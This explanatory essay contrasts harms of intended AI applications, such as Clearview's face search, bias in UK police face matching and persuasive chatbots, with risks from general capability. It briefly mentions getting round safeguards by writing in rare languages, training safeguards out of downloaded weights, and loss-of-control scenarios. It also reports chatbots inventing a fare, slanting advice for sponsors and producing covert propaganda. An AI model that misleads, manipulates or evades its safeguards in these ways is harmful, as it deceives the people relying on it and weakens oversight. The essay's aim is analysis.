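# How AI risks from general capability differ from harms of intended applications

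## Two ways an AI system can do harm

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can do harm through the job its maker built it for, or through something else it happens to be able to do. A face-matching tool can do the first kind of harm when someone photographs a passer-by and the tool finds the person's name by comparing the picture with a store of named faces. The tool has worked as advertised, and the passer-by has lost the anonymity that strangers in a street normally have. A coding assistant can do the second kind. A company sells it to help programmers write and repair software, and a tester later finds that it can also locate the weak point in a corporate network and write the program that gets through it. The company did not set out to build that ability, which came with the assistant's skill at writing code.

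The face-matching case is a *harm of an intended application*, meaning harm that follows when a system serves its intended purpose, or tries to and fails. The *intended purpose* is the use for which a provider builds, sells or documents the system. Harm to an innocent person from a wrong match therefore counts, as does harm from a correct one. The coding assistant carries a *general-capability risk*, meaning a risk from what a system is able to do, whatever its provider built it for and whether a person directs it or it acts unasked. Loss of privacy, biased decisions, misinformation and lost work mostly follow from intended applications. The usual examples of general-capability risk are computer intrusion, self-copying and help with biological weapons.

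### Where the extra abilities come from

Engineers build the two products differently. The face matcher is a *task-specific system*, meaning that its developers train and test it for a single defined task. They collect pairs of photographs, label each pair (same person or different people) and adjust the system until its answers agree with the labels. They keep some labelled pairs out of training, run the finished system on those, and count the two kinds of error it can make, false matches and missed matches. The system takes in photographs and outputs a score, so a user can't get it to write a computer program, however they word the request.

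A coding assistant usually runs on a *general-purpose model*, which developers train without one specific task in mind and people can adapt to many tasks through instructions or further training. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), the interim report that opened a series of international expert reports chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes the training with an example. The model receives the first 500 words of a Wikipedia article and has to predict the 501st. Its first predictions are random. After each mistake, the training procedure slightly changes the numbers inside the model, called its *weights*, and the predictions improve over a vast quantity of text.

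Training a model to predict the next word does not specify a particular job for it. The training text comes from all over the internet, and a good prediction depends on the kind of text. Continuing a recipe requires some pattern of how cooking proceeds, continuing a program requires the rules of the programming language, and continuing a security bulletin requires the connection between a flaw and the way an intruder exploits it. The same training objective rewards all of this, so the model develops these abilities together.

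The model produced by this first stage only continues text. Developers then train it further, on examples of good answers and on human ratings, until it follows instructions and the user can set the task by typing it. This second stage steers the model but doesn't reliably remove abilities. In the second full report of the series, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out that predicting the next word and giving people accurate help are aims that "only partially align", and that the safeguards developers add later may not hold for every input. A user can sometimes get round them by writing in a language that was rare in the training data.

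Developers can also remove dangerous text from the training data before training starts. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which such filtering kept models from acquiring knowledge about biological threats, though they say it may also remove some useful abilities. Filtering would probably help less with the coding assistant, because repairing a security flaw requires much of the same knowledge as exploiting it.

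Some abilities come to light only after training, for two reasons. First, they can be hard to predict. Bengio and colleagues use the term *emergent capabilities* for abilities that arise unexpectedly in training and that a developer could not confidently forecast even with full information about the training setup. Second, nobody can observe an ability directly. As Bengio explains in the interim report, researchers see only what a model does in particular circumstances and infer from that what it could do. For instance, users found that some models that had been on the market for a while could solve harder problems when told to think step by step, an ability the models had had all along. Connecting a model to a web browser can have a similar effect, since it gives the model the means to do new things. Testers call their effort to bring out the most a model can do *elicitation*. If they put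 little effort into elicitation, a test that finds no dangerous ability is weak evidence that the model has none.

The line between the two kinds of system is not always clear. A hospital supplier might take a general-purpose model, train it further on X-ray images and sell it only for reading X-rays. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) still counts such a model as general-purpose, on the grounds that narrowing its main use does not change what kind of model it is. It also counts AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules and cannot hold a conversation, because researchers can use it for many distinct tasks in biology.

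### Where product safety normally begins

Engineers who assess a machine or a medical device start from its intended purpose. A hedge trimmer, for example, might be intended for an adult to cut hedges in dry weather with both hands on the grips. The engineers then consider foreseeable misuse by ordinary people, such as trimming in the rain or leaning out one-handed from a ladder. For both intended use and misuse, they ask how someone could get hurt, then change the design, fit a guard or print a warning. Finally, they decide whether the product's benefits justify the remaining risk.

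The face-matching tool fits this sequence fairly well. Its purpose is to propose names for a photograph. An operator could foreseeably misuse it by treating a proposed name as proof. Part of the remaining risk is its error rate, which the developers have already measured. The sequence deals less well with a passer-by whom the tool identifies correctly but who objects to its purpose, since neither safeguards nor a lower error rate would resolve that objection.

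With the coding assistant, the difficulty comes at the first step. The provider can write down a purpose, but that purpose is a poor guide to what the underlying model can do. Bengio observes in the interim report that the uses of general-purpose AI are often not defined in advance and only lightly restricted, and the 2025 report gives the example of one system that can offer medical advice, check computer code for vulnerabilities and generate photographs. Testing it in every setting where it might be used is hardly possible. Unplanned uses can also spread quickly. According to Bengio, academic cheating went from negligible to widespread within a year. A teacher who saw a program write fluent essays could have predicted the cheating without knowing what the program was for. Such harms can be foreseen, but only by starting from what the system can do. Some developers accordingly set *capability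 thresholds*, levels of ability at which they require stronger safeguards.

Foreseeable misuse of a product like a hedge trimmer is mostly carelessness, but in AI safety *misuse* means deliberately using a system to cause harm against its developer's intentions. *Uplift* is how much more a given person can achieve with the model than with the tools they already had. Suppose that 20 people in 100 can complete a difficult laboratory task with an internet search, and 30 in 100 can when they also have the model. The uplift is ten percentage points. Quoting only the 30 per cent would attribute to the model successes that were possible with the search engine alone. Uplift also depends on who the people are, since a novice and a trained biologist need different kinds of help.

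*Marginal risk* applies the same subtraction to society as a whole, taking the risk with a model minus the risk without it. Bengio and colleagues note that if each new model adds only a little to the risk from earlier models, every release can look acceptable while the total risk grows large.

A risk from general capability can arise without a malicious person. An *agent* is a model that uses tools, such as a browser or a file system, to take a series of actions toward a user's goal with little step-by-step direction. Because the agent works out the steps, it may use an ability that the user never had in mind. People also have less chance to intervene before a mistake does damage, which is the main reason Bengio and colleagues give for treating agents as a heightened risk.

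The same abilities can carry quite different risks depending on the *release condition*, the way a developer makes a model available. Bengio and colleagues describe a range of options, from keeping the model within the company to publishing its weights for anyone to download, sometimes with the training data and code. In between, a company may offer the model through an app, let outside programmers send requests to it, or let customers train it further for their own needs. A company that hosts its own model can correct a fault for all users at once or close an account. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the company cannot recall them, and a skilled user can train the safeguards out of a copy.

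### The categories of the International AI Safety Reports

All three reports in Bengio's series sort risks another way, by how the harm happens. The categories in the 2026 edition are misuse, where someone sets out to cause harm; malfunctions, where a system fails or behaves in unexpected and harmful ways; and systemic risks, which come from widespread use across society and the economy. (The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, for a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models.) Bengio and colleagues say the three categories can overlap and do not cover every risk.

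These categories cut across the distinction between intended applications and general capability. Bengio and colleagues classify as malfunctions both chatbots that give misleading advice, which is a product failing at its job, and loss of control, meaning scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Loss of control depends on how capable the system is, not on what it was sold to do. Among systemic risks, job losses are a harm of an intended application when companies buy software to do those jobs. Student cheating, which has disrupted school assessment on a similar scale, comes from a general ability to write.

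Some misuse is both a general-capability risk, because the harm goes against the model developer's wishes, and a harm of an intended application. "Nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a sexual image, are an example. When such an app runs on a general-purpose image model, the model's developer will call it misuse, but it is what the app's seller intended. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries that Bengio and colleagues cite, 2.2 per cent said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. The two kinds of harm will overlap wherever one company builds a product with a narrow purpose on another company's general-purpose model.

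The scope of the series has also changed. The 2025 report treated bias as a malfunction and privacy as a systemic risk, and it had sections on copyright and the environment. The 2026 report leaves out all four. In his foreword, Bengio attributes the change to "extensive consultation" and a decision to concentrate on emerging risks, which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, where uncertainty is high and careful analysis is most valuable. Bengio and colleagues add that they want to complement other assessments of the broader concerns, including the work of a United Nations scientific panel on AI. They do not claim that bias or privacy has become less important or been solved. The change also does not limit the report to risks from general capability, because the 2026 report keeps its section on the labour market and adds one on human autonomy, and much of the harm in both comes from products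 doing what their makers intended.

The series has also been limited to general-purpose AI from the beginning, leaving out risks from "narrow AI", its name for task-specific systems. In 2025, Bengio justified this by the speed of progress in general-purpose AI and by how little research its risks had received. He acknowledged that narrow systems can do serious harm too, such as biased hiring decisions, car crashes and bad medical recommendations. The best-known international survey of AI risk therefore doesn't cover an ordinary face-matching tool, however much harm the tool does.

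The distinction concerns where a risk comes from, not how large the harm is or how soon it arrives. Harms of intended applications can be immediate, as when a false match leads to someone's detention, but they also include large-scale unemployment, and economists disagree about whether that will happen. General-capability risks can move from conjecture to fact quite quickly. In May 2024, Bengio found no substantial evidence that general-purpose AI could automate sophisticated cybersecurity tasks. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that criminal groups and state-associated attackers were actively using it in their operations, and that an AI agent in one competition had identified 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software.

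## Face recognition in policing: privacy and bias

Police mostly use face recognition to identify a person in a photograph, such as a still from a shop's security camera. The software is a task-specific system, and both its correct and incorrect matches can do harm. An incorrect match can send police to the home of someone who had nothing to do with the crime.

### How a face search works

Face recognition software turns each face into a long list of numbers that act as coordinates. Developers trained the software on labelled pairs of photographs, so two photographs of the same person land closer together than photographs of different people. The database operator computes the coordinates of every stored face in advance. When an officer uploads a new picture, the *probe image*, the software computes its coordinates and returns the nearest stored photographs in order of similarity.

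There is always a closest match among the stored faces, even if the person in the probe image has never been in the database. Operators therefore usually set a *threshold*, a similarity score that a stored face must reach before the software returns it. A high threshold excludes most wrong faces but also some right ones, for instance when the person has aged or turned partly away from the camera. A lower threshold returns more of those right faces, but also more strangers. Better software can reduce both kinds of error, but someone still has to choose how many innocent people may appear as candidates to find one more suspect.

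### Clearview AI: privacy loss without a fault

Clearview AI, a New York company, sells face search to police and security agencies. In a 2023 press release, the company described its product as a way to identify suspects and victims after a crime by matching their photographs against more than 30 billion publicly available images of faces.

The Upper Tribunal's *ICO v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), a British judgment, describes how the company gathered its images. The account rests on findings that a lower court, the First-tier Tribunal, made from the evidence of Clearview's lawyer. Programs called scrapers copy pictures from public web pages, along with the web address, any caption and, on social media, the name and description on the profile. They do not get past passwords. Some websites have a file with instructions for scrapers to keep out, which Clearview's own general scraper follows but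 its contractors' scrapers do not. In October 2022 the database held over 20 billion images, and one estimate put its growth at 75 million a day.

A customer who uploads a probe image receives up to 120 pictures, each with a coloured circle showing how closely it matches and a link to the page it came from. The software does not confirm a match, so the customer must judge whether any of the pictures shows the same person. From the sample results in evidence, the First-tier Tribunal could make out people's relationships, whether they had children, where they lived, what work they did, whether they smoked or drank, and whether police had arrested them.

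The Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI €30.5 million in May 2024 and announced the fine that September. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*, the company had no legal basis for using the data of people in the Netherlands, processed their biometric data unlawfully, did not properly inform them, and did not answer two people's requests to see their data. Clearview's chief legal officer called the decision "unlawful, devoid of due process" and "unenforceable", as Claims Journal reported in *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog* (2024).

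In Britain, the dispute has been over whether UK law applies to Clearview at all. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data regulator, fined the company £7.5 million in 2022 and ordered it to delete UK residents' data. In 2023 the First-tier Tribunal held that the ICO had no power to do so, because Clearview's customers were foreign police and security agencies. The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025, holding that "monitoring" people's behaviour can include automatically collecting and sorting their data for possible later use, with no human watching. It sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide Clearview's appeal against the fine, so whether the company broke UK law remained undecided, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

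Even the first point is in dispute again, because Clearview took the case to the Court of Appeal, which heard it in October 2026. Biometric Update reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that the company argues that the law covers only those who do the monitoring themselves, and that the deletion order would put it out of business. In Canada, the Court of Appeal for British Columbia upheld a regulator's findings against Clearview in February 2026. In *Beyond BC* (2026), the law firm Borden Ladner Gervais concludes from the judgment that putting a photograph online does not by itself allow others to collect it, and that a company's purpose must be one a reasonable person would consider appropriate.

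None of these cases depends on a wrong match. The First-tier Tribunal found that Clearview's search scored above 99 per cent on a standard test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and that accuracy makes the privacy problem worse. Suppose someone photographs 100 strangers leaving a protest, all of whom have pictures somewhere online. A tool that finds the right person 99 times in 100 exposes 39 more of them than one that succeeds 60 times. The more accurate tool also tends to find more pictures of each person, from different years and places, which together reveal more about that person's life. Greater accuracy protects people whom a poor tool would have named by mistake, but not those who are named correctly.

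The harm to privacy occurs even when no user is malicious. A police officer who follows the rules and searches for a real suspect is using a database that contains billions of pictures of people whom nobody suspects of anything. Clearview responds that its tool has helped investigators solve thousands of cases, including crimes against children. If the company's count is right, it is a reason to accept the loss of privacy, but the loss still occurs. Anyone who knew that a company planned to make strangers' faces searchable could have predicted that loss without testing the software.

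### Testing the UK police search for bias

British forces share a different tool, which searches police photographs of people in custody held in the Police National Database. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports about 19 million of these images and around 25,000 searches a month. The German company Cognitec supplies the matching software.

In December 2025 the Home Office published *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of that software by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute. The testers had photographs of 401 volunteers, some from acting and extras agencies and the rest police cadets under 18. They placed one police-style photograph of each volunteer among about 180,000 real custody pictures and searched with other photographs of the volunteers. With no threshold on the similarity score, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510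 of 3,513 searches.

The testers then ran 3,914 searches with the right person's photograph missing from the database, so any match had to be wrong. The *false positive rate* is the share of these searches that returned a match above the threshold. The table gives the results at five thresholds, by the ethnic group of the person in the probe image.

| Threshold | Right person returned, when present | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
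|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, a search with an Asian person's photograph was about 100 times as likely to return a stranger as a search with a white person's. At 0.70 it was about four times as likely, but the gap between the two rates had grown from 4 to 32 percentage points. The same software can therefore look extremely or moderately biased, depending on the threshold and on whether one divides the rates or subtracts them. The rate of false matches also varied by sex and age. At 0.80 it was 0.4 per cent for Black men and 9.9 per cent for Black women, and 5.2 per cent for people in their twenties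 and 0.1 per cent for those over 41.

The ratio of 100 is less certain than the existence of a gap, because the rate for white people at 0.80 is so low that its margin of error is as large as the rate. A few more false matches would change the ratio a great deal. The gap between white people and the other two groups is far too large to be due to chance, but the difference between Asian and Black people could be.

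Setting the threshold at 0.90 removed the false positives, but the software then missed some groups more often than others. It found 98 per cent of the Asian volunteers it should have found, 91 per cent of the white ones and 87 per cent of the Black ones. At that setting, a search is more likely to miss a Black suspect or leave a Black missing person unidentified.

A false match directly affects the person in the custody database whose photograph is returned, not the unknown person in the probe image. The two are usually of the same sex and ethnic group, so the number of false matches in each group also depends on how often police search for people in that group. The laboratory used arrest figures to estimate this effect. White men made up about 69 per cent of arrests and would be 29 per cent of the wrong top candidates at a threshold of 0.70, still the largest group. Black women made up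 1 per cent of arrests but would be 9 per cent of the wrong candidates.

Police chiefs knew about the bias before the public did. According to Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the laboratory's work had reached them by September 2024, and the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the problem. The share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained of losing leads, and the council reversed the order the next month. Judging that decision would require knowing how many of the lost leads were correct, which the drop does not show. The ICO learned of the bias only in late November 2025, a delay that its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called disappointing.

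The Home Office and the council have declined to disclose the current threshold. The Home Office says that, at the setting police use, the software finds the right person in over 99 per cent of searches where that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, the software reaches that figure only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, where the large gaps between groups also appear. The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm that it says police can use at settings with no significant difference between groups.

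### The arrest of Alvi Choudhury

In January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton for a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, 100 miles away. Wilding and Booth, in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, report that Thames Valley Police had run footage of the burglar through the national face recognition search, which returned Choudhury's photograph. By his account, the man in the footage looked about ten years younger, with lighter skin, a bigger nose and no beard. Choudhury offered evidence that he had been in work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary. Police held him for almost ten hours and released him at two in the morning.

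The national rules should have prevented this. The Home Office describes a match as intelligence, not evidence. A trained operator and then an investigating officer must each compare the pictures by eye, and investigators must look for other evidence before acting. Thames Valley Police says its officers did compare the pictures themselves, and on that basis it denies that the arrest was unlawful. It also told Choudhury that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". His solicitor, Gould, argues in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* (2026) that officers ignored the distance, Choudhury's clean record and the age of the photograph, which police had taken more than four years before the burglary. Gould is pursuing a claim for damages and chose these points to support it, but officers could have checked each one.

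Comparing the pictures by eye is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the software has already picked the photographs that most resemble the suspect out of 19 million. An officer who agrees that the two faces look alike has mostly confirmed that the software found a similar face. Checking where Choudhury was that day would have provided independent evidence.

Group error rates cannot prove that bias caused this match, because the software makes mistakes with every group. The case does show how one error can lead to another. Choudhury's photograph was in the database only because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out, and had released him without charge. Police have now taken a second photograph of him. According to Wilding and Boffey, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database as of November 2025. That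 count may well be too low, because it relies on forces reporting their own mistakes.

### When most alerts are wrong

Police also scan crowds live, comparing every passing face with a list of wanted people. Wilding and Booth report that Thames Valley Police has scanned around 100,000 faces this way since December 2025 and made six arrests as a result. Scanning that many faces can produce many wrong alerts even if the error rate is very low.

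Suppose cameras scan 100,000 people, of whom 20 are wanted. The software recognises 90 per cent of wanted people and raises a false alert for 1 in every 10,000 others. It will correctly flag 18 wanted people and wrongly flag about 10 others. About 36 per cent of the 28 alerts will therefore point to the wrong person, despite the low error rate, because so few people in the crowd are wanted. If only two were wanted, the same software would still raise about 10 false alerts but fewer than two true ones.

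Now suppose that one group makes up a tenth of the crowd and a tenth of the wanted people, and that its false-alert rate is ten times higher, at 1 in 1,000. Its 9,998 innocent members set off about 10 false alerts, and its two wanted members set off 1.8 true alerts on average, so about 85 per cent of alerts for this group are wrong. For everyone else the figure is still 36 per cent. The whole crowd now sets off about 19 false alerts and 18 true ones, and the group accounts for more than half of the false ones.

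An officer who has learned from experience that about two in three alerts are correct will badly overestimate the reliability of an alert about someone from this group. The officer would not see the problem in the overall figure either, because just under half of the alerts across the whole crowd are still correct.

(These rates are not comparable with those in the laboratory's table. A false-alert rate counts mistakes per person scanned, while the laboratory counted them per search of a whole database.)

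### What the tests can and cannot settle

The analyst can do these calculations because the purpose is fixed. Matching faces has a right answer, so a tester can mark every result as correct or wrong. The inputs are photographs of faces, so 401 volunteers with cameras can supply realistic ones. The people at risk of a false match are mainly those in the custody database, and the tester can break them down by age, sex and ethnic group. A police force can then lower the measured error rate by changing one setting, with a known increase in missed suspects. Biased error is in this sense a foreseeable and measurable harm, and Home Office tests had already found in 2022 that women received more false positives than men.

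The measurement is still limited because the volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, while footage of a burglary often isn't. The real database is also about 100 times larger than the test database, so it contains more people who resemble any given suspect, and false positives at the same threshold are probably more common. Tests closer to actual police use could reduce both limitations.

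The laboratory also left the human check out of its study, so its error rates cover only the candidate list. Whether a wrong candidate is wrongfully arrested depends on what officers do next. Researchers could test this by giving officers lists that contain only wrong faces and counting how often they pick one. The Home Office has instead asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use the search.

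Even a perfectly accurate and unbiased face recognition search would let police identify anyone whose face is in the database, including people they arrested and never charged, so error rates cannot settle whether police should run such searches at all. Lawmakers and courts have to decide which searches are acceptable, and the EU has banned some uses outright. In Britain, the High Court ruled in 2026 that the Metropolitan Police's live scanning was lawful. *Police slammed for 'Orwellian overreach'*, from GB News, reports that the claimants intend to appeal. The government has since announced a law that would set out specific powers for face recognition and create an independent body to oversee it, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*.

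## Persuasive chatbots and misinformation

Charities, political campaigns and shops pay people to change other people's minds, and a chatbot can now do some of that work. The same general-purpose model can canvass, tutor or spread propaganda, depending on its instructions. Persuasion is therefore an intended application when a charity buys a chatbot to raise money, but a general-capability risk when someone uses a writing assistant to deceive voters.

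### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, worked with the University of Oxford to compare chatbots with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 typed conversations. The results are in Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint first released in June 2026 as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*.

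In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100. A web application then paired them at random with a chatbot or a human persuader, without telling them which, and they rated the position again after the conversation. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The persuasive effect is the difference in final ratings between the persuasion and control groups, adjusted for initial ratings.

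The human persuaders included members of the public, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, debaters from world championships, and 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations each. Experts could prepare in advance and compete for cash bonuses.

The chatbots still changed opinions more than the debaters and canvassers did. In the first experiment, the debaters moved opinion by 6.0 points less than the chatbots. The researchers then gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at key moments, but the chatbots still had a 4.1-point advantage. The canvassers moved opinion by 6.9 points, 5.9 less than the chatbots they competed with.

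In the fourth experiment, eighteen canvassers and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to persuade participants to give part of a £1 study bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the chatbot by 21.3 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective. That ratio compares the increases, not the total sums given, and the researchers had provided the money that participants gave.

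Canvassers may well be more persuasive in person than in a chat window, but the experiments did not test that. Most of the effect on opinion wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the chatbot nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

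### Why more claims persuade more people

The chatbots replied in under a second with messages of 294 words on average, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to send 54. To find out how much this mattered, the researchers slowed a chatbot to the debaters' pace and shortened its messages to match. Its effect fell by 4.2 points, to the level of the coached debaters.

The slower chatbot also made fewer checkable factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how far the groups moved opinion. This might be because each claim adds a little to the effect, because a longer list is more likely to include the one argument that a particular person cares about, or because people take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

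In an earlier and larger project, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had already linked a chatbot's persuasiveness to the number of claims it makes. They tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults, varying the models' instructions, training and size to see what made a chatbot more persuasive.

Models moved opinion by 10.6 points when the researchers told them to argue from facts and evidence, compared with 8.3 points when they were told simply to be as persuasive as possible, a gain of 27 per cent. Some techniques from political psychology did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive, including deep canvassing, in which the persuader encourages people to talk about their own experiences.

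Further training could increase persuasiveness even more, by up to 51 per cent. In the most successful method, the researchers trained a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted shift. This raised the effect of a small model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as a version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. The small model is freely downloadable, so others could do the same with their own copies.

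Making the models bigger helped less. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. Giving the models personal information about the participant added less than half a point, although many people fear that chatbots will persuade by tailoring arguments to the individual.

### How accuracy fell

Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI model with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims made by the chatbots, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81 per cent of the claims as accurate. However, several of the changes that made chatbots more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. The table shows how four changes affected persuasiveness and accuracy, in percentage points. An asterisk marks a difference that could be due to chance.

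| Change | Persuasive effect | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (downloadable models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on about 9,000 persuasive conversations (same models) | +0.3* | +4.9 |
| Instruction to make up facts instead of using real ones (one large model) | −0.7* | −2.5 |

The instruction to argue from facts also made claims less accurate. With it, 62 per cent of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

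A likely explanation is that the operator wants replies that change minds and selects for them through instructions or training. Replies with more claims change more minds, so the chatbot makes more claims. The newer GPT-4o made over 25 per conversation when the researchers told it to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise. But each side of an argument has a limited number of well-established facts. Once the model has used those, it has to continue with weaker claims, some of them false. The selection process does not penalise false claims because it measures only the change in opinion.

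In the 2026 experiments, participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

The experiments did not directly test whether the model runs short of good facts, so that step is an inference. Better evidence suggests that false claims are a by-product of making many claims, not the reason the chatbot persuades. When the researchers told a model to make facts up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A company could therefore probably reduce the errors without losing much persuasiveness if it replaced false claims with true ones. Accuracy and persuasiveness also do not always trade off. Training on persuasive conversations improved accuracy without reducing persuasiveness, and in the 2026 experiments some models were more accurate than the human persuaders.

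A company that optimises only for persuasion could still spread a lot of false information. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average. Those combinations made about 22 claims per conversation, 30 per cent of them inaccurate (six or seven false claims), compared with an average of five to six claims, 16 per cent of them inaccurate (about one false claim).

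### Error, slant and deception

A chatbot can give someone a false belief by making a mistake. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an AI system that cited a nonexistent reduced fare for bereaved passengers. This is a harm of an intended application, and it requires no malicious person. A transport company can foresee such errors from the chatbot's purpose and estimate how common they are by checking a sample of answers against its fare rules.

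A company that pays for a chatbot can use it to mislead people without the chatbot saying anything false. Suppose a heating company pays for a chatbot that advises homeowners, and the chatbot mentions every study in which a heat pump saved money and none in which it didn't. Each claim would pass a fact-check, but the homeowner would still overestimate the chance of saving money. Bengio and colleagues report that many companies are beginning to place sponsored content in chatbot conversations or to use AI sales agents. Anyone who knows who is paying can foresee the slant, but an accuracy test would miss it. A tester would have to ask the same questions with and without the sponsor's instructions and compare what the chatbot leaves out.

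It is harder to say when such a slant becomes wrong. Experts often distinguish rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments, from manipulation, which influences people without their full awareness, but disagree about where the boundary is. EU policymakers have the same difficulty defining harmful manipulation in law.

Covert campaigns hide who is behind a message. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine such campaigns that used its Claude models. In Bangladesh, one person working from a rural district ran a program that requested fabricated news in batches of 15 headlines and three detailed stories. This person wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". Anthropic considers this misuse. Like student cheating, it was foreseeable from what the model can do but not from its purpose.

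Some covert campaigns also have paying clients. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news websites, with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, to a French advertising agency called LKM Company. The sites took different political sides, apparently depending on who was paying. Anthropic traced another operation, with about 1,000 fake social media accounts aimed mainly at Malaysia, to a technology company in Istanbul that sold access to the system. These businesses sold covert influence as a product, just as the sellers of "nudify" apps sell sexual images.

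### Arguments need an audience

A persuasive argument has no effect on people who never read it. Bengio and colleagues point out that getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it, and AI mainly reduces the cost of production. The experiments avoided this problem by paying people to take part. Outside a study, few people may want to spend 15 minutes discussing housing policy with a stranger's chatbot.

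Evidence from real campaigns mostly supports this objection. Anthropic reports that most of the content it found attracted little or no genuine engagement. The company rates campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one, for content that stays within a single community on one platform, to six. It rated the French and Malaysian operations two because their content appeared in several places but did not spread beyond their own accounts. A Russian operation in the Central African Republic reached four. Its operator used Claude to prepare material for a radio station that already broadcast daily, so the operator did not have to find an audience.

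OpenAI reports a similar pattern in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). Some AI-written posts received tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch received almost none. The posting accounts' popularity probably mattered more than the use of AI. In another case, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but status reports that the user later uploaded for editing suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The wider effort involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, so help from another chatbot would probably have added little.

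These reports cover only the operations that the companies catch, and the companies catch some of those early. Anthropic says it stopped the French network before it could build an audience, so the low rating may partly reflect the company's intervention.

Most of the campaigns also used AI to write posts and articles, not to hold conversations. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. The failure of fake news sites is therefore weak evidence about chatbots that talk to people one at a time. At least one campaign did try conversation. Anthropic reports that an operation aligned with an exiled Iranian opposition movement cloned an activist's account and used it to talk live with his contacts inside Iran.

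A developer can measure a model's persuasiveness and accuracy before release, but the size of its audience depends on who later uses the model and through which channels. The objection that a persuasive model still needs an audience is weakest for assistants that people already use. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. A company that slanted its own assistant, for a sponsor or for itself, would not need fake accounts or a radio station to reach people. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the related concern that developers could influence public debates by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

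Nobody knows how large that influence would be. The long-term results show what remained months after the experimental conversations, but people may consult an assistant every day. Repeated use might sustain or strengthen the effect, or people might learn to discount what the assistant tells them. Researchers could test this by giving participants either a slanted or a neutral assistant for several months and then comparing their opinions.

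## Automation of entry-level work

A company that buys software to answer its customers' emails is paying for work that people used to do. If the software performs well, the company needs fewer people to answer emails, or can put off hiring the next one. The saving that the seller advertises comes from the job that someone doesn't get. As with Clearview's face search, the harm can occur without a fault or a malicious person, and a better product can make it worse.

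A company that saves money by automating work might cut its prices, win more customers and end up employing more people. Economists therefore can't infer job losses just from a list of tasks AI can do. They start with such a list, then check what happened to employment.

### Scoring an occupation

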